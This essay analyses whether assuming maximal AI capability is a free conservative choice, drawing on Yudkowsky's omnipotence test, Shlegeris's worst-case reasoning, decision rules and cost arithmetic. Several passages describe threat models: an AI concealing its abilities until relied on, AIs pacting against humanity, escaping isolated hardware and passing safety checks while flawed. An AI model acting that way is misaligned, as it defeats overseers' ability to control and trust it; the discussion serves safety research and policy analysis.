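# Is Assuming Maximal AI Capability a Free Conservative Choice?

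## The claim and the reasons given for it

Nobody knows how capable future AI systems will be, so people who plan for the risks of advanced AI often assume maximal capability. They reason that a defence that holds against the most capable AI also holds against every weaker one, so the assumption can only err on the safe side. On this view, if the AI turns out weaker than assumed, the defence will have been stronger than necessary, but nobody will be worse off.

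Capability means what an AI system can know, work out or do, as opposed to what it tends or tries to do. A capability assumption is the level of ability that a plan, design or policy takes as given, and a maximal assumption puts no limit on that level. A maximal assumption goes further than assuming superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", and a system could meet that definition while lacking facts, time, money or a working laboratory. An adversary is anyone or anything that looks for ways to defeat a defence, so a burglar is an adversary of a lock but rust is not. A choice is conservative when, if it proves wrong, the error is on the safer side.

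The doubtful step in the argument is "nobody is worse off". Money, researchers' time and public attention spent on one defence can't be spent on another. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the opportunity cost, and the short argument leaves it out. Whether the opportunity cost is small enough to ignore depends largely on what the assumption is used for, and people have used it for quite different purposes.

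### The toll bridge

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early and influential version of the argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which he wrote for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The work is about how to design what he called Friendly AI, an AI that benefits people and does not harm them.

Yudkowsky pointed out that "conservative" can mean opposite things to a forecaster and to an engineer. To estimate revenue conservatively, a toll bridge builder assumes that only half the expected number of drivers will turn up, which guards against bankruptcy. When estimating load conservatively, the same builder guards against collapse by assuming ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

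Yudkowsky then filled in two columns for AI. A cautious futurist would assume that an AI improves itself slowly and with human help, that it takes months or years to pass the human level, that it has to cooperate with people to survive, and that people can shut it down if the first version goes wrong. A cautious designer should instead assume that the AI directs its own rapid improvement, that it becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, that it has advanced nanotechnology and doesn't need the world economy, and that the first version must contain no error that people cannot undo. He also listed more ordinary problems, such as buggy hardware and programmers who have made fundamental philosophical mistakes.

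Two arguments support the designer's column. The first is that an AI that stays friendly when armed with nanotechnology would probably stay friendly in charge of a city's traffic, much as a minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks, while the reverse is doubtful. The second is that more lives are at stake with the powerful AI. A traffic AI has a few million lives in its care and a nanotechnology AI has billions, so on a plain count of lives a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI matters as much as the certainty of the traffic one, since a thousandth of several billion is several million. Yudkowsky did not take this calculation literally, but he thought it showed that planners should weigh stakes along with probabilities. The calculation is a reason to prepare for the powerful AI, but not a reason to think the same preparation would make the traffic AI safe. That depends on whether safety measures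 for a powerful AI also work for a weaker one, as a tank bridge works for lighter vehicles.

His further reason was that a solution relying on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false might work very well for a while and then fail completely once the AI outgrew it. He ruled out such solutions because Friendly AI, in his sense, covered every system able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including any that had advanced far past that point.

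Yudkowsky did not call the assumption free. He wrote that engineers can always make assumptions so conservative "that the problem becomes impossible". His example was a system so stupid when it starts to improve itself that perhaps no amount of training could plant anything lasting in it. He recommended overdesign, "especially when it costs very little", and told designers not to give up too soon, since the conservative case might be easier to handle than they expected. That is a guess, and it could be right for some designs and wrong for others.

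The bridge analogy also uses a large but finite margin, ten times the expected traffic. When Rob Bensinger (2023) quoted the passage in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a commenter compared planning for an AI that invents nanotechnology to worrying that a bridge will speed up its traffic a million times. Bensinger answered that he was not asking for much conservatism. He wanted people to act on scenarios they themselves considered roughly 10% likely, and he reserved the word "conservative" for hedging against chances of one in a thousand. This is a good defence of taking powerful AI seriously, but it does not justify removing every limit on the AI's assumed capability.

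### The omnipotence test

In a chapter drafted for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) dropped the limit on the AI's power, describing absolute power as a conservative engineering assumption because it exposes broken designs. He later turned this assumption into a test. In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky and others last updated in April 2016, the designer imagines that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the code would then lead to disaster, the designer should treat that as a bug and fix it, however remote the scenario.

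Yudkowsky uses an analogy from space flight. Suppose NASA engineers discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, they would conclude that the program mishandles some general case, which the alignment happened to reveal. Yudkowsky imagines an omnipotent AI to expose flaws in a design in the same way, and he doesn't need to expect that such an AI will exist. If a design would become harmful at unlimited power, its safety depends on a guess about what the AI cannot find out or do, and designers have no good way to be sure of such guesses.

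For example, a plan in which programmers watch for sudden gains in ability and then press a pause button works only if the gains come slowly enough for a person to react. In a design that passes the test, the AI itself detects any ability that nobody has vetted and stops until someone approves it. Yudkowsky prefers lists of permitted plans to lists of forbidden ones for a similar reason. When strange new options open up, an AI limited to permitted plans leaves them alone until people have looked at them.

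So a design can pass without a barrier that would hold against an omnipotent opponent, which no barrier could do. It passes if the AI stays harmless or shuts down when something odd happens. In a companion entry, Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky calls security against a superintelligence unobtainable and advises designers to avoid ever needing it. This changes the original claim quite a lot, because "a defence that holds against the most capable AI" can then only mean an AI that does not attack, or one that nobody builds.

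Yudkowsky's scheme also allows for physical containment, but under a different assumption about the AI's capability. Having designed an AI that does not want unapproved contact with the outside world, the builders might also put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the AI's harmlessness fails. Yudkowsky has designers plan the cage against an AI with "realistic amounts of power" that cannot break the laws of physics, and he calls guessing an agent's actual capabilities a reasonable project for this purpose. Designers therefore assume no limit on capability when they work on the AI's own goals and behaviour, but an estimated limit when they plan the cage.

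He also concedes that meeting the NASA standard may not always be worth the effort. He writes that for a word processor nobody uses for anything critical, hunting down exotic bugs might be a poor use of limited resources, and the developers could wait for a customer to complain. He thinks the effort is worthwhile for an advanced AI, because a failure would be catastrophic and developers can't wait for one before fixing the problem.

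In the discussion under the omnipotence test, a commenter whom another participant calls Paul objected that an AI system may have many interacting parts, and the world may contain many AI systems. He asked whether everything must stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient while the others do not. Paul thought this would be a nice property to have but "pretty ambitious". He did not expect huge gaps in power to develop without being noticed by the AI systems that would be designing new ones, so he thought the decision to design for such gaps depended on the empirical question of how plausible they are. He was not much persuaded by the argument that a design that fails when the gap is large enough cannot be trusted when it is small, at least where engineers can say fairly precisely how small the gap must be.

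Yudkowsky answered that a system has a design fault if it behaves unsafely when part A gets too much smarter than part B. He said it should detect the gap and limit A, suspend itself or fail safely in some other way. The discussion then turned to what would keep Paul's system safe in that case, and another participant pointed out that Paul had only called the case unlikely, not safe.

Yudkowsky's answer is strong in one respect, since engineers can build a detector without first settling how often gaps will open. But someone has to choose the size of gap that trips the detector, and that is the kind of bounded estimate Paul wanted to rely on. The detector also has to work on a part that may already have surpassed it.

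### Four uses of the assumption

People use the assumption of maximal AI capability, or something near it, in at least four ways: as a forecast, as a design requirement, as a simplification for research and as a premise for policy. An argument for using it in one of these ways does not justify using it in the others. For example, a forecaster can be right to answer "unlikely" about a system that a designer is right to call "unsafe".

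As a forecast, the assumption is that AI will probably become extremely powerful. Yudkowsky held this view in 2001, separately from his engineering argument. He pictured a very powerful AI and a very rapid takeoff partly because that was the conservative case, and also because he thought it the most likely one. Bensinger similarly expects AI to achieve nanotechnology within a few months to a few years of matching human scientists and engineers. Only evidence can support such a forecast, and calling it cautious doesn't make it more likely.

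Testing does give forecasters some reason to guess high. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that an assessment turns up is typically only a lower bound on the worst harm the model could do. A careful forecaster should therefore put the danger above the test result, though a lower bound gives no indication of how far above. (The same document describes such evaluations as "conservatively biased" towards underestimating the risk. That is the toll bridge's revenue sense of the word, still in use alongside the engineering sense after twenty-five years.)

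A design requirement works differently, because it specifies what the product must withstand. The omnipotence test would still apply even if we forecast that no AI will ever come near omnipotence, just as NASA's code would still contain its bug after a century without planetary alignments. Conversely, an engineer who specifies fifteen-ton trucks gives no one a reason to expect them. The proper objections to a design requirement are that meeting it would take too many resources or that nothing could meet it.

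Researchers also use the assumption to make a problem cleaner. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2021), gives the example of cryptographers who wanted to know how two people can communicate privately, and who assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. The cryptographers did not believe that anyone was usually listening, but they wanted either a method that works in every milder situation or the knowledge that they would have to keep eavesdroppers out some other way. Some alignment researchers similarly assume that they will have no tools for looking inside a model, because they want a method that does not depend on such tools. If the assumption makes the problem insoluble, they can drop it and lose only their own time.

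The assumption bears on what governments should allow. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose a treaty that would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a count of the arithmetic that goes into training) and monitor those above 10²². They set these limits conservatively because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and because a limit set too high could do enormous damage. By their figures, the ban would rule out new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, an existing model that took about four times the permitted amount. They acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing beneficial AI, creating some new openings for authoritarian power, losing the American lead, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Yudkowsky reasons in the same way in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an April 2026 essay that calls for a legal line drawn "sharply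 and conservatively". Both proposals depend only on the premise that the dangerous level may be close, not on AI being omnipotent, and people who never accepted that premise would share the burden.

Unlike the omnipotence test, the treaty also depends on a forecast. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. If the real figure were one in a billion, their limit on training would be hard to justify, but a program with a known fault would still have the fault. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that emergency planners facing deep uncertainty cannot simply follow the most likely forecast and must consider the whole range of possibilities. That means looking beyond the middle of the range, but it is also a reason not to plan only for the top.

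### Six reasons for worst-case thinking

Shlegeris wrote his essay the day after he noticed that he had been mixing up two reasons for pessimism. He sets out six reasons and argues that each needs a different reply when somebody objects that a scenario is far-fetched.

The reason that comes closest to supporting a maximal assumption is that something is optimizing against you, searching through possible actions for one that gets past your defences. If a hostile AI proposes actions and ten smart people check them for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap that the people miss. When critics call this far-fetched, people who make the argument agree that the harmful action would be very odd, but add that a powerful search selects for exactly such odd actions. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes a similar point with Quicksort, a standard sorting method. Its running time can grow with the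 square of the list's length, but programmers accept this because it is usually fast. The paper argues that good average performance is little reassurance with a highly capable AI, because the AI is itself good at finding the rare case that fails.

Shlegeris accepts that a sceptic can still win the argument by showing that no adversarial selection is going on, that no harmful action exists, or that the harmful actions are too hard for the adversary to find. Because of this last possibility, even here the conclusion depends on an estimate of how well the attacker can search. Shlegeris makes such an estimate himself when he gives less weight than Yudkowsky does to a scenario in which an AI becomes superintelligent during training and uses unknown physics to escape an isolated computer. He thinks the AI would more likely wait until its developers connected it to the internet.

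Things can also go badly without an opponent, because most of the available options are bad. Shlegeris's example is training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts a model until it performs well. The procedure doesn't search for dangerous models, but if most of the models it could produce are dangerous, it will probably produce one. If half of them were safe, people would have a 50% chance of surviving. (People disagree about whether training should ever count as an adversary.) If a critic calls the scenario far-fetched, someone who relies on this reason should reply that it is about as likely as claimed, and then discuss what the range of possible models looks like.

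A researcher who wants a general solution, as cryptographers do, would give roughly the opposite reply. They would agree that the situation is surprisingly bad, but add that a solution to it would work in nearly any situation, so it is worth attempting until someone shows that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible. A researcher may also focus on bad worlds because effort matters most there. That researcher would grant that the scenario is improbable and defend the choice by the difference the work could make. For anyone who already thinks disaster is more likely than not, however, the same reasoning favours focusing on worlds that are better than expected.

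Many unlikely failures can also add up. Shlegeris thinks it unlikely that a terrorist will infiltrate the team labeling an AI's training data and poison the data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a one in two hundred chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%. Shlegeris accepts that this particular failure probably won't happen but says preventing it is still worth "some people's time", a modest claim that leaves open how many people.

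The last reason, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people plan too optimistically. Shlegeris gives it only a line, and the natural reply to "far-fetched" is to point to how comparable plans turned out. Yudkowsky gives some examples in his May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could correct faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. A decade later NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

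The people behind both missions were careful and knew their physics, so the losses are good evidence for wide margins and for distrusting any plan to fix things later. But neither probe had an adversary. The losses show how much engineers can overlook, and that would be true even if AI never advanced further.

At the end of his essay, Shlegeris adopts Mary Phuong's suggestion to separate the question of when people should believe that things will go badly from the question of when they should focus their efforts on the cases where things do. A hostile search and a mostly bad set of options are reasons to believe that things will go badly, and a record of optimistic planning is one in a looser sense. The other three are reasons to focus effort on the bad cases, and a person can accept all of them while expecting things to turn out fine. But focusing on the worst case takes effort away from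 something else, so nobody can judge these three reasons without first estimating the value of that alternative.

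## When preparing for the strongest AI also covers weaker AI

The short argument for a maximal assumption skips several steps, and writing them in makes it possible to check them. Suppose we rank AI systems by capability, from very weak at the bottom to unlimited at the top. A measure is anything people do to reduce the danger, such as encrypting files or having someone check an AI's work. Call a measure adequate at some level if it keeps the harm from an AI of that level within what people will accept. Planners who assume the maximum look for a measure that is adequate at the top, and adopt it in place of the one they would otherwise have chosen. This costs nothing only if four conditions hold:

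1. Coverage: a measure that is adequate at the top is also adequate at every lower level.
2. Price: the measure costs no more than the one it replaces, counting opportunity cost.
3. Existence: some measure is adequate at the top.
4. No side effects: adopting the measure does not itself change how AI develops or how other people act.

A measure that costs slightly too much to count as free may still be well worth buying, but someone has to compare its cost with the harm it prevents. Some side effects are also welcome, but a planner has to find out which ones.

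Ranking AIs from weaker to stronger is also a simplification, because a "weaker" system may be weaker only at some things. For example, an AI can be superhuman at finding flaws in software and mediocre at calming an angry customer.

### Coverage and price

Preparing for the strongest AI also covers weaker AI when the danger comes from an attacker and the safeguard blocks everything the strongest attacker could try. A weaker attacker can only try things that a stronger one could also try, so the safeguard stops it too, just as a lock that stops the best burglar also stops less skilled ones.

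Preparing for the strongest AI doesn't cover weaker AI when the safety measure needs the AI to be good at something. Yudkowsky's alternative to a pause button is an AI that notices when it has gained an ability nobody has vetted, and stops. Such an AI has to understand a fair amount about itself, and one that understood slightly too little would carry on without noticing. Plans in which one AI supervises another have the same weakness, because a mediocre supervisor may be useless even if a highly capable one would be adequate. Weak systems also do harm by mistake. If an all-knowing AI could be dangerous only because of its goals, getting those goals right would be enough to make it safe, but a weaker AI with the same goals might still confuse two drugs.

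Passwords are a good example of the price condition. *Extreme Security*, an essay comparing AI alignment with computer security, begins by asking what makes "password" a bad password. In the discussion below the essay, a participant suggests 18 random hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f) instead. There are 16¹⁸ of these, or about 5 × 10²¹. Someone who knew exactly how the owner had chosen the password, and who could make a trillion guesses a second, would still need about 150 years to try them all. Software can create and store a password like this as easily as a bad one, so the extra strength costs almost nothing. (Longer encryption keys are usually cheap too, though not always.)

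The same essay gives examples where stronger defences require sacrifices. High-frequency traders sometimes leave a known flaw in their software because fixing it would slow them down by a millisecond. A ruler whose only enemy is a fool should spend his money on something other than higher walls. The essay recommends planning for the particular attacker you face when strong defences require large sacrifices, performance matters a lot and the attacker is predictable. The first two conditions often hold for AI developers, but the third is doubtful, and the essay concedes that such reasoning is fragile when a mistake could end the world.

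### When nothing works against the strongest AI

Sometimes a complete fix exists. In Yudkowsky's space-flight example, NASA's engineers can rewrite the code to handle every planetary alignment. Yudkowsky is hopeful but less certain that a complete fix exists for an AI's own design. The omnipotence test in Arbital rests partly on his belief that it "ought to be possible" for a system to detect that something strange has happened and suspend itself. Walls, monitors and human inspectors can't be a complete fix, because an AI with no limit on what it can know or do gets past all of them.

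If AI capability is rated from 1 to 10 and three defences are adequate up to levels 3, 5 and 8, an AI at level 10 defeats all three. Planners who consider only level 10 therefore have no reason to prefer one defence to another, and since each costs money, the cheapest choice is to do nothing. Yet if the AI turns out to be at level 6, the third defence holds. Even rough probabilities would help the planners choose. If every level from 1 to 10 is equally likely, the defences work 30%, 50% and 80% of the time, and the planners can weigh those figures against what each defence costs.

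The other way out is to prevent anyone from building the AI, so that there is nothing to defend against. That may well be the right policy, and there are reasons for the treaty Scher and colleagues propose that don't depend on AI being omnipotent. But a ban is also a partial defence. To judge it, planners have to estimate how well governments can find hidden computers and how hard other governments will try to cheat, and assuming maximal AI capability doesn't help them estimate either.

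*Extreme Security* includes a dialogue in which this happens repeatedly. Alice proposes a tool that shows what an AI is trying to achieve, and Bob replies that the AI may have altered itself in anticipation. Charlie suggests having two AIs debate each other, but Bob thinks they might learn to read each other's code and make a pact against humanity. Denice suggests cataloguing what current systems can do and using only the weaker ones to help with the harder safety problems. Bob answers that an AI might hide its full power until people relied on it.

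The essay admits that Bob may be a caricature. All three of his objections describe something that could happen, but he gives the AI whatever ability would defeat the latest proposal, and he could do that to any proposal. The essay argues that anyone who says an oversight method will fail, and not merely that it is extremely risky, needs to show why training would produce the particular mind that defeats it.

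One commenter tries to do this for Bob. AI developers train models and reject those that fail their safety checks. The models that pass are either safe or flawed in a way the checks miss. If safe models are rare enough, most of the models that pass will be dangerous, even if only an unusual flaw could get past the checks. For example, if there is one safe model for every ten flawed ones that pass, a developer who picks a passing model at random has a one in eleven chance of getting a safe one.

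This is a better argument than Bob's, and it doesn't assume an AI with unlimited capability. It also lets us rank partial defences. If a developer improved its checks so that they let through one bad model instead of ten, its chance of picking a safe model would rise to 50%.

Yudkowsky's designers have dropped the assumption of maximal capability by the time they plan the Faraday cage, so they can compare one barrier with another.

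### Side effects

A developer can put a computer in a Faraday cage without making anyone else's AI stronger or giving rivals much reason to hurry. But if a government announces that the first country to build advanced AI will rule the world, it gives its rivals a reason to hurry, even if it meant the announcement as a warning.

Companies can also undermine their own plans by acting on a high estimate of AI. In August, a researcher writing in Fortune (2026) described an analysis of millions of employee reviews, thousands of financial reports and hundreds of announcements about AI investment and layoffs. Staff attitudes towards AI were among the strongest predictors of how productive a firm was with AI, and job cuts worsened those attitudes. The researcher concluded that laying people off to pay for AI cancels out the expected gain. Some of this link may have another cause, since a struggling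 firm is likely to have both layoffs and unhappy staff. But the mechanism is plausible, because employees who expect to lose their jobs to a tool have little reason to make it work.

### When a high estimate is the reckless one

When the question is whether an AI could get past a defence, more capability means more danger, so the cautious estimate is high. But when people want to rely on the AI to check safety work, replace staff or solve climate change later, the danger is that it will be less able than they thought, so the cautious estimate is low. Yudkowsky's toll bridge builder likewise estimates revenue low and load high.

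Denice's plan requires the same helper AIs to be good enough to solve hard safety problems but too weak to deceive her. She should therefore guess low about their ability to do safety research and high about their ability to deceive. If she assumes maximal capability throughout, she will rightly worry about deception but wrongly take the helpers' safety research to be sound. Assuming maximal capability is cautious only where greater ability would make things worse.

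### Relying on AI that fell short

Commonwealth Bank of Australia made this mistake on a small scale in 2025. After introducing a voice bot for simple customer enquiries, it announced at the end of July that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank withdrew the redundancies within weeks. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank's admission that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and reports the union's account that call volumes had been rising.

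The Swedish payments company Klarna also began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive acknowledged that it had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*).

Ford's mistake, relying on AI tools without experienced engineers, was harder to reverse. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) reports that Charles Poon, the company's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had wrongly believed it could bring in AI and still get a high-quality product. Experienced engineers had left before anyone built their knowledge into the automated tools, which then amplified poor inputs instead of catching design flaws. Ford rehired, newly hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers, and this year JD Power placed it above every other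 mainstream brand for initial quality, which had not happened for 16 years. Poon was vague about why the earlier engineers had left, so Ford may not have cut their jobs because of AI. Ford also still credits AI with part of the improvement.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a much larger but less clear case. It lost about 31,000 employees in 2025, or 28% of its workforce. *The Trump administration’s IRS cuts undermined filing season performance* (Chen, 2026) reports that officials typically defended the cuts by pointing to what technology could do. Expected automation (not only AI) was therefore a justification for the cuts, though not necessarily their cause. The agency was hiring again within seven months. Its project to digitise paper returns had fallen behind and could not take over the work, and the average wait to reach a person by phone rose from eight minutes to fourteen.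 The cuts also delayed the technology. The IT division lost 29% of its staff and did not finish updates needed for paper returns until mid-February, about three weeks into the filing season.

But predictions of a collapse were also wrong. *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (Hussein, 2026) reports that the national taxpayer advocate, an independent watchdog within the IRS, had expected worse. Most people got their refunds without significant delay, partly because of automation. People with unusual problems fared badly, and only 19% of calls to the line for identity theft victims got through.

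Enforcement weakened too. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that audit revenue fell 35% in fiscal 2025. Total enforcement revenue fell much less, from $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion, which was still more than in 2023, and total tax receipts reached a record. Automation could evidently do much of the routine work, but not the work that needed human judgement.

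It is hard to tell how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites studies in which roughly a third of companies that had tried to replace workers with AI either rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Bussewitz notes that companies don't always announce a change of mind, so the true share may be higher. But reversals may also seem more common than they are, because a company whose chatbot does the job well rarely makes the news.

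The financial results are not impressive either. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80% reported workforce reductions, but these did not correlate with higher returns (Angelo, 2026). In March, a researcher behind a survey of chief financial officers told Fortune (2026) that productivity gains from AI were still more hoped for than real.

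We also can't take companies' stated reasons for layoffs at face value. Amazon's chief executive predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, but after the first round of layoffs he blamed "culture" and too many layers of management, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. Only 1% of the laid-off American workers Gallup surveyed in early 2026 named AI as the main cause.

All of these cases involve the tools that companies had at the time. A voice bot from 2025 is poor evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do in a call centre, and a redundancy that was a mistake one year might make sense the next. The bank could have cheaply checked whether its bot could handle the work by keeping its 45 people for a few more months while it watched the call volumes. Organisations can also check this by testing an AI on their own work.

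Climate policy is an example with a longer delay. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2024 that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". According to TechSpot, he had been asked whether AI's growing demand for energy was compatible with climate goals. Schmidt said the world would miss those goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". His case therefore depends on both a high estimate of AI and a low estimate of everything else. Betting on AI would give up whatever conservation could have achieved, which is nothing only if conservation really is hopeless.

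In *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*, written for a consultancy on energy-efficient software, Cruz (2026) calculates from company data that the four largest cloud and AI providers emit roughly 60 to 80% more than when they made their climate pledges. Barrett (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* that Meta is reconsidering its goal as AI drives up its emissions. These figures don't prove that anyone delayed other measures because they trusted AI to fix the climate, since the companies want to sell AI and might have built the same data centres anyway.

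The industry has presented little evidence for the hope that AI will benefit the climate. Joshi (2026) examined prominent claims of such benefits in *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for environmental campaign groups. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. Most concerned older, specialised kinds of AI, which use far less energy than the chatbots behind much of the recent growth. AI may still produce a breakthrough in clean energy, but anyone relying on one has to guess whether and when it will come.

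### Six measures against the four conditions

The table applies the conditions to six measures that people propose for advanced AI. Under existence, it shows whether each measure would be adequate against an AI with no limits. The answers are rough and depend heavily on how people carry out each measure. Stronger encryption comes closest to being free. Incident reporting, in which developers tell a regulator or each other about failures, is cheap and useful but doesn't protect against an AI that wins the first time. Secrecy and a single project do worst because both can make matters worse if AI turns out to be only moderately capable.

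| Measure | Coverage | Price | Existence | No side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger encryption | Yes: a weaker code-breaker has no extra options | Nearly: it usually takes a little more computing | Partly: an AI can steal the key or trick its owner | Mostly yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes: people can learn more from failures they survive | Nearly: it takes staff time | No: the first failure may be the last, or the AI may hide it | Partly: others can fix the same flaw, but details may help attackers |
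| Human review | Mostly: weaker AI hides less but makes more mistakes | No: it takes salaries and time | No: people can't check what they can't understand | Partly: others may relax because they trust the reviewers |
| Delayed release | Mostly: outsiders can't misuse a model they don't have | No: users wait for the benefits | No: the AI may do harm inside the company | No: rivals may catch up, and defenders get the tool later |
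| Secrecy about research | Doubtful: outsiders can't find flaws in ordinary systems | No: researchers repeat each other's work | No: an unlimited AI can rediscover the secret | No: rivals may imagine a bigger lead and speed up |
| Concentrating development in one project | No: with controllable AI, the main danger may be the people in charge | No: it gives up competition and independent checks | No: a single project can still lose control | No: it concentrates power and may provoke rival projects |

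## Comparing the costs of overestimating and underestimating

None of these six measures fully meets all four conditions, so preparing for highly capable AI nearly always has drawbacks. Whether a measure is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely such AI is, how much harm it would do and how well the measure would work.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not highly capable AI ever arrives. Let p be the probability that it arrives, L the loss it would then cause, and e the share of that loss the precaution would prevent. On average the precaution saves p × e × L, so it is worth taking if p × e × L is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than the break-even probability, C / (e × L).

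Suppose a government can spend $10 million to isolate the computers that run its AI from the internet. If highly capable AI arrives while they are still connected, the country will lose $1 billion, and isolation would avert 80% of that loss. Isolation breaks even if the probability of such AI arriving is 10 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 1.25%. A government that puts the probability at 2% should pay, because it gets $16 million of expected protection for $10 million.

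Suppose the government could instead spend the same $10 million on repairing flaws in hospital software, and that there is a 60% chance that AI will become moderately capable, enough to help criminals exploit those flaws and cause a loss of $100 million. The repairs would avert 90% of that loss, so they are worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 100, or $54 million. If the government can afford only one of the two, isolation is the better choice when it is worth more than $54 million, which requires p to exceed 54 / 800, or 6.75%. At a probability of 5%, isolation would be worth $40 million, four times its price, but the repairs would still be worth more.

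The gap between 1.25% and 6.75% is the opportunity cost. The repairs would have left the country $44 million better off after paying for them, and isolation needs another 5.5 percentage points of probability to make up for that. If the government could afford both, the break-even would drop back to 1.25%. (Money may not be what is scarce, of course. A rich company with few experienced security engineers faces the same choice over their time.)

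The example assumes that isolation gives no protection against moderately capable AI. If it also averted half of the hospital loss, perhaps because criminals could no longer steal the government's AI, it would be worth another $30 million and the break-even would fall to 3%. If it averted as much of the hospital loss as the repairs do, for the same price, it would be the better choice at any p above zero. The short argument for a maximal assumption takes this last case for granted.

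### Choosing without probabilities

Planners who don't trust any estimate of p can use rules that leave it out. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes the two best known. Maximin, which Abraham Wald studied in 1950, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic, and in a 1951 review of Wald's book he suggested what economists now call minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for that situation would have.

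The table shows the government's total cost in millions of dollars, which is the price of the precaution plus any remaining loss. Weak AI causes no loss.

| Choice | Weak AI | Moderately capable AI | Highly capable AI | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 790 |
| Repair hospital software | 10 | 20 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 800 |
| Isolate the computers | 10 | 110 | 210 | 210 | 90 |

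Both rules select isolation whether p is 30% or one in a billion, because p isn't in the table. At a p of 1%, isolation saves $8 million on average and costs $10 million, while the repairs leave the country $44 million better off. Yet both rules rank the repairs below doing nothing, because in the worst case the repairs cost $10 million and don't reduce the loss.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that if the government can split its budget, maximin still puts everything into one option, while minimax regret divides the money to balance the two possible mistakes. If each dollar bought the same amount of protection as the last, minimax regret would put about 90% of the budget into isolation and 10% into repairs, which would lower the largest regret from $90 million to about $81 million. The split depends on the sizes of the losses but still not on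 p.

Maximin and minimax regret also disagree if no defence works against highly capable AI. Suppose isolation averted none of the $1 billion loss. Maximin would then recommend doing nothing, the same mistake that planners make when they consider only level 10. Minimax regret would choose the hospital repairs, with a largest regret of $10 million, because a loss that no option could prevent doesn't count as regret. Minimax regret is therefore a better rule than maximin for anyone who thinks a sufficiently capable AI would defeat every defence.

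However, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), minimax regret very often violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the ranking of the others. For example, a town that prefers a bridge to a ferry might switch to the ferry after learning that it could also build a tunnel.

Someone also has to decide which situations go in the table. If the government thought highly capable AI was impossible and deleted that column, both rules would choose the hospital repairs. The rules therefore recommend isolation if p is one in a billion and repairs if p is zero, even though those probabilities are almost the same. Dominitz and Manski say that planners should list the situations that are realistic given the evidence, and they suggest calling someone a "nihilist" if their list is so long that it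 disregards credible information. They admit that "realistic" is hard to define. Still, anyone who lists an AI with no limits has judged how plausible it is, and much of the appeal of assuming the worst was avoiding that judgement.

### When the loss is extinction

The strongest reply to this arithmetic is that $1 billion is far too small for L, because a highly capable AI might kill everyone. If we raise L to $1 trillion, the break-even p against the hospital repairs falls from 6.75% to about one in 15,000. People who also count the generations that would never be born will set L so much higher that almost any p exceeds the break-even.

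In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their publication AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. But they grant that a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, and that conclusion doesn't depend on infinite stakes. A precaution against extinction can be well worth taking even if it will almost certainly turn out to be unnecessary.

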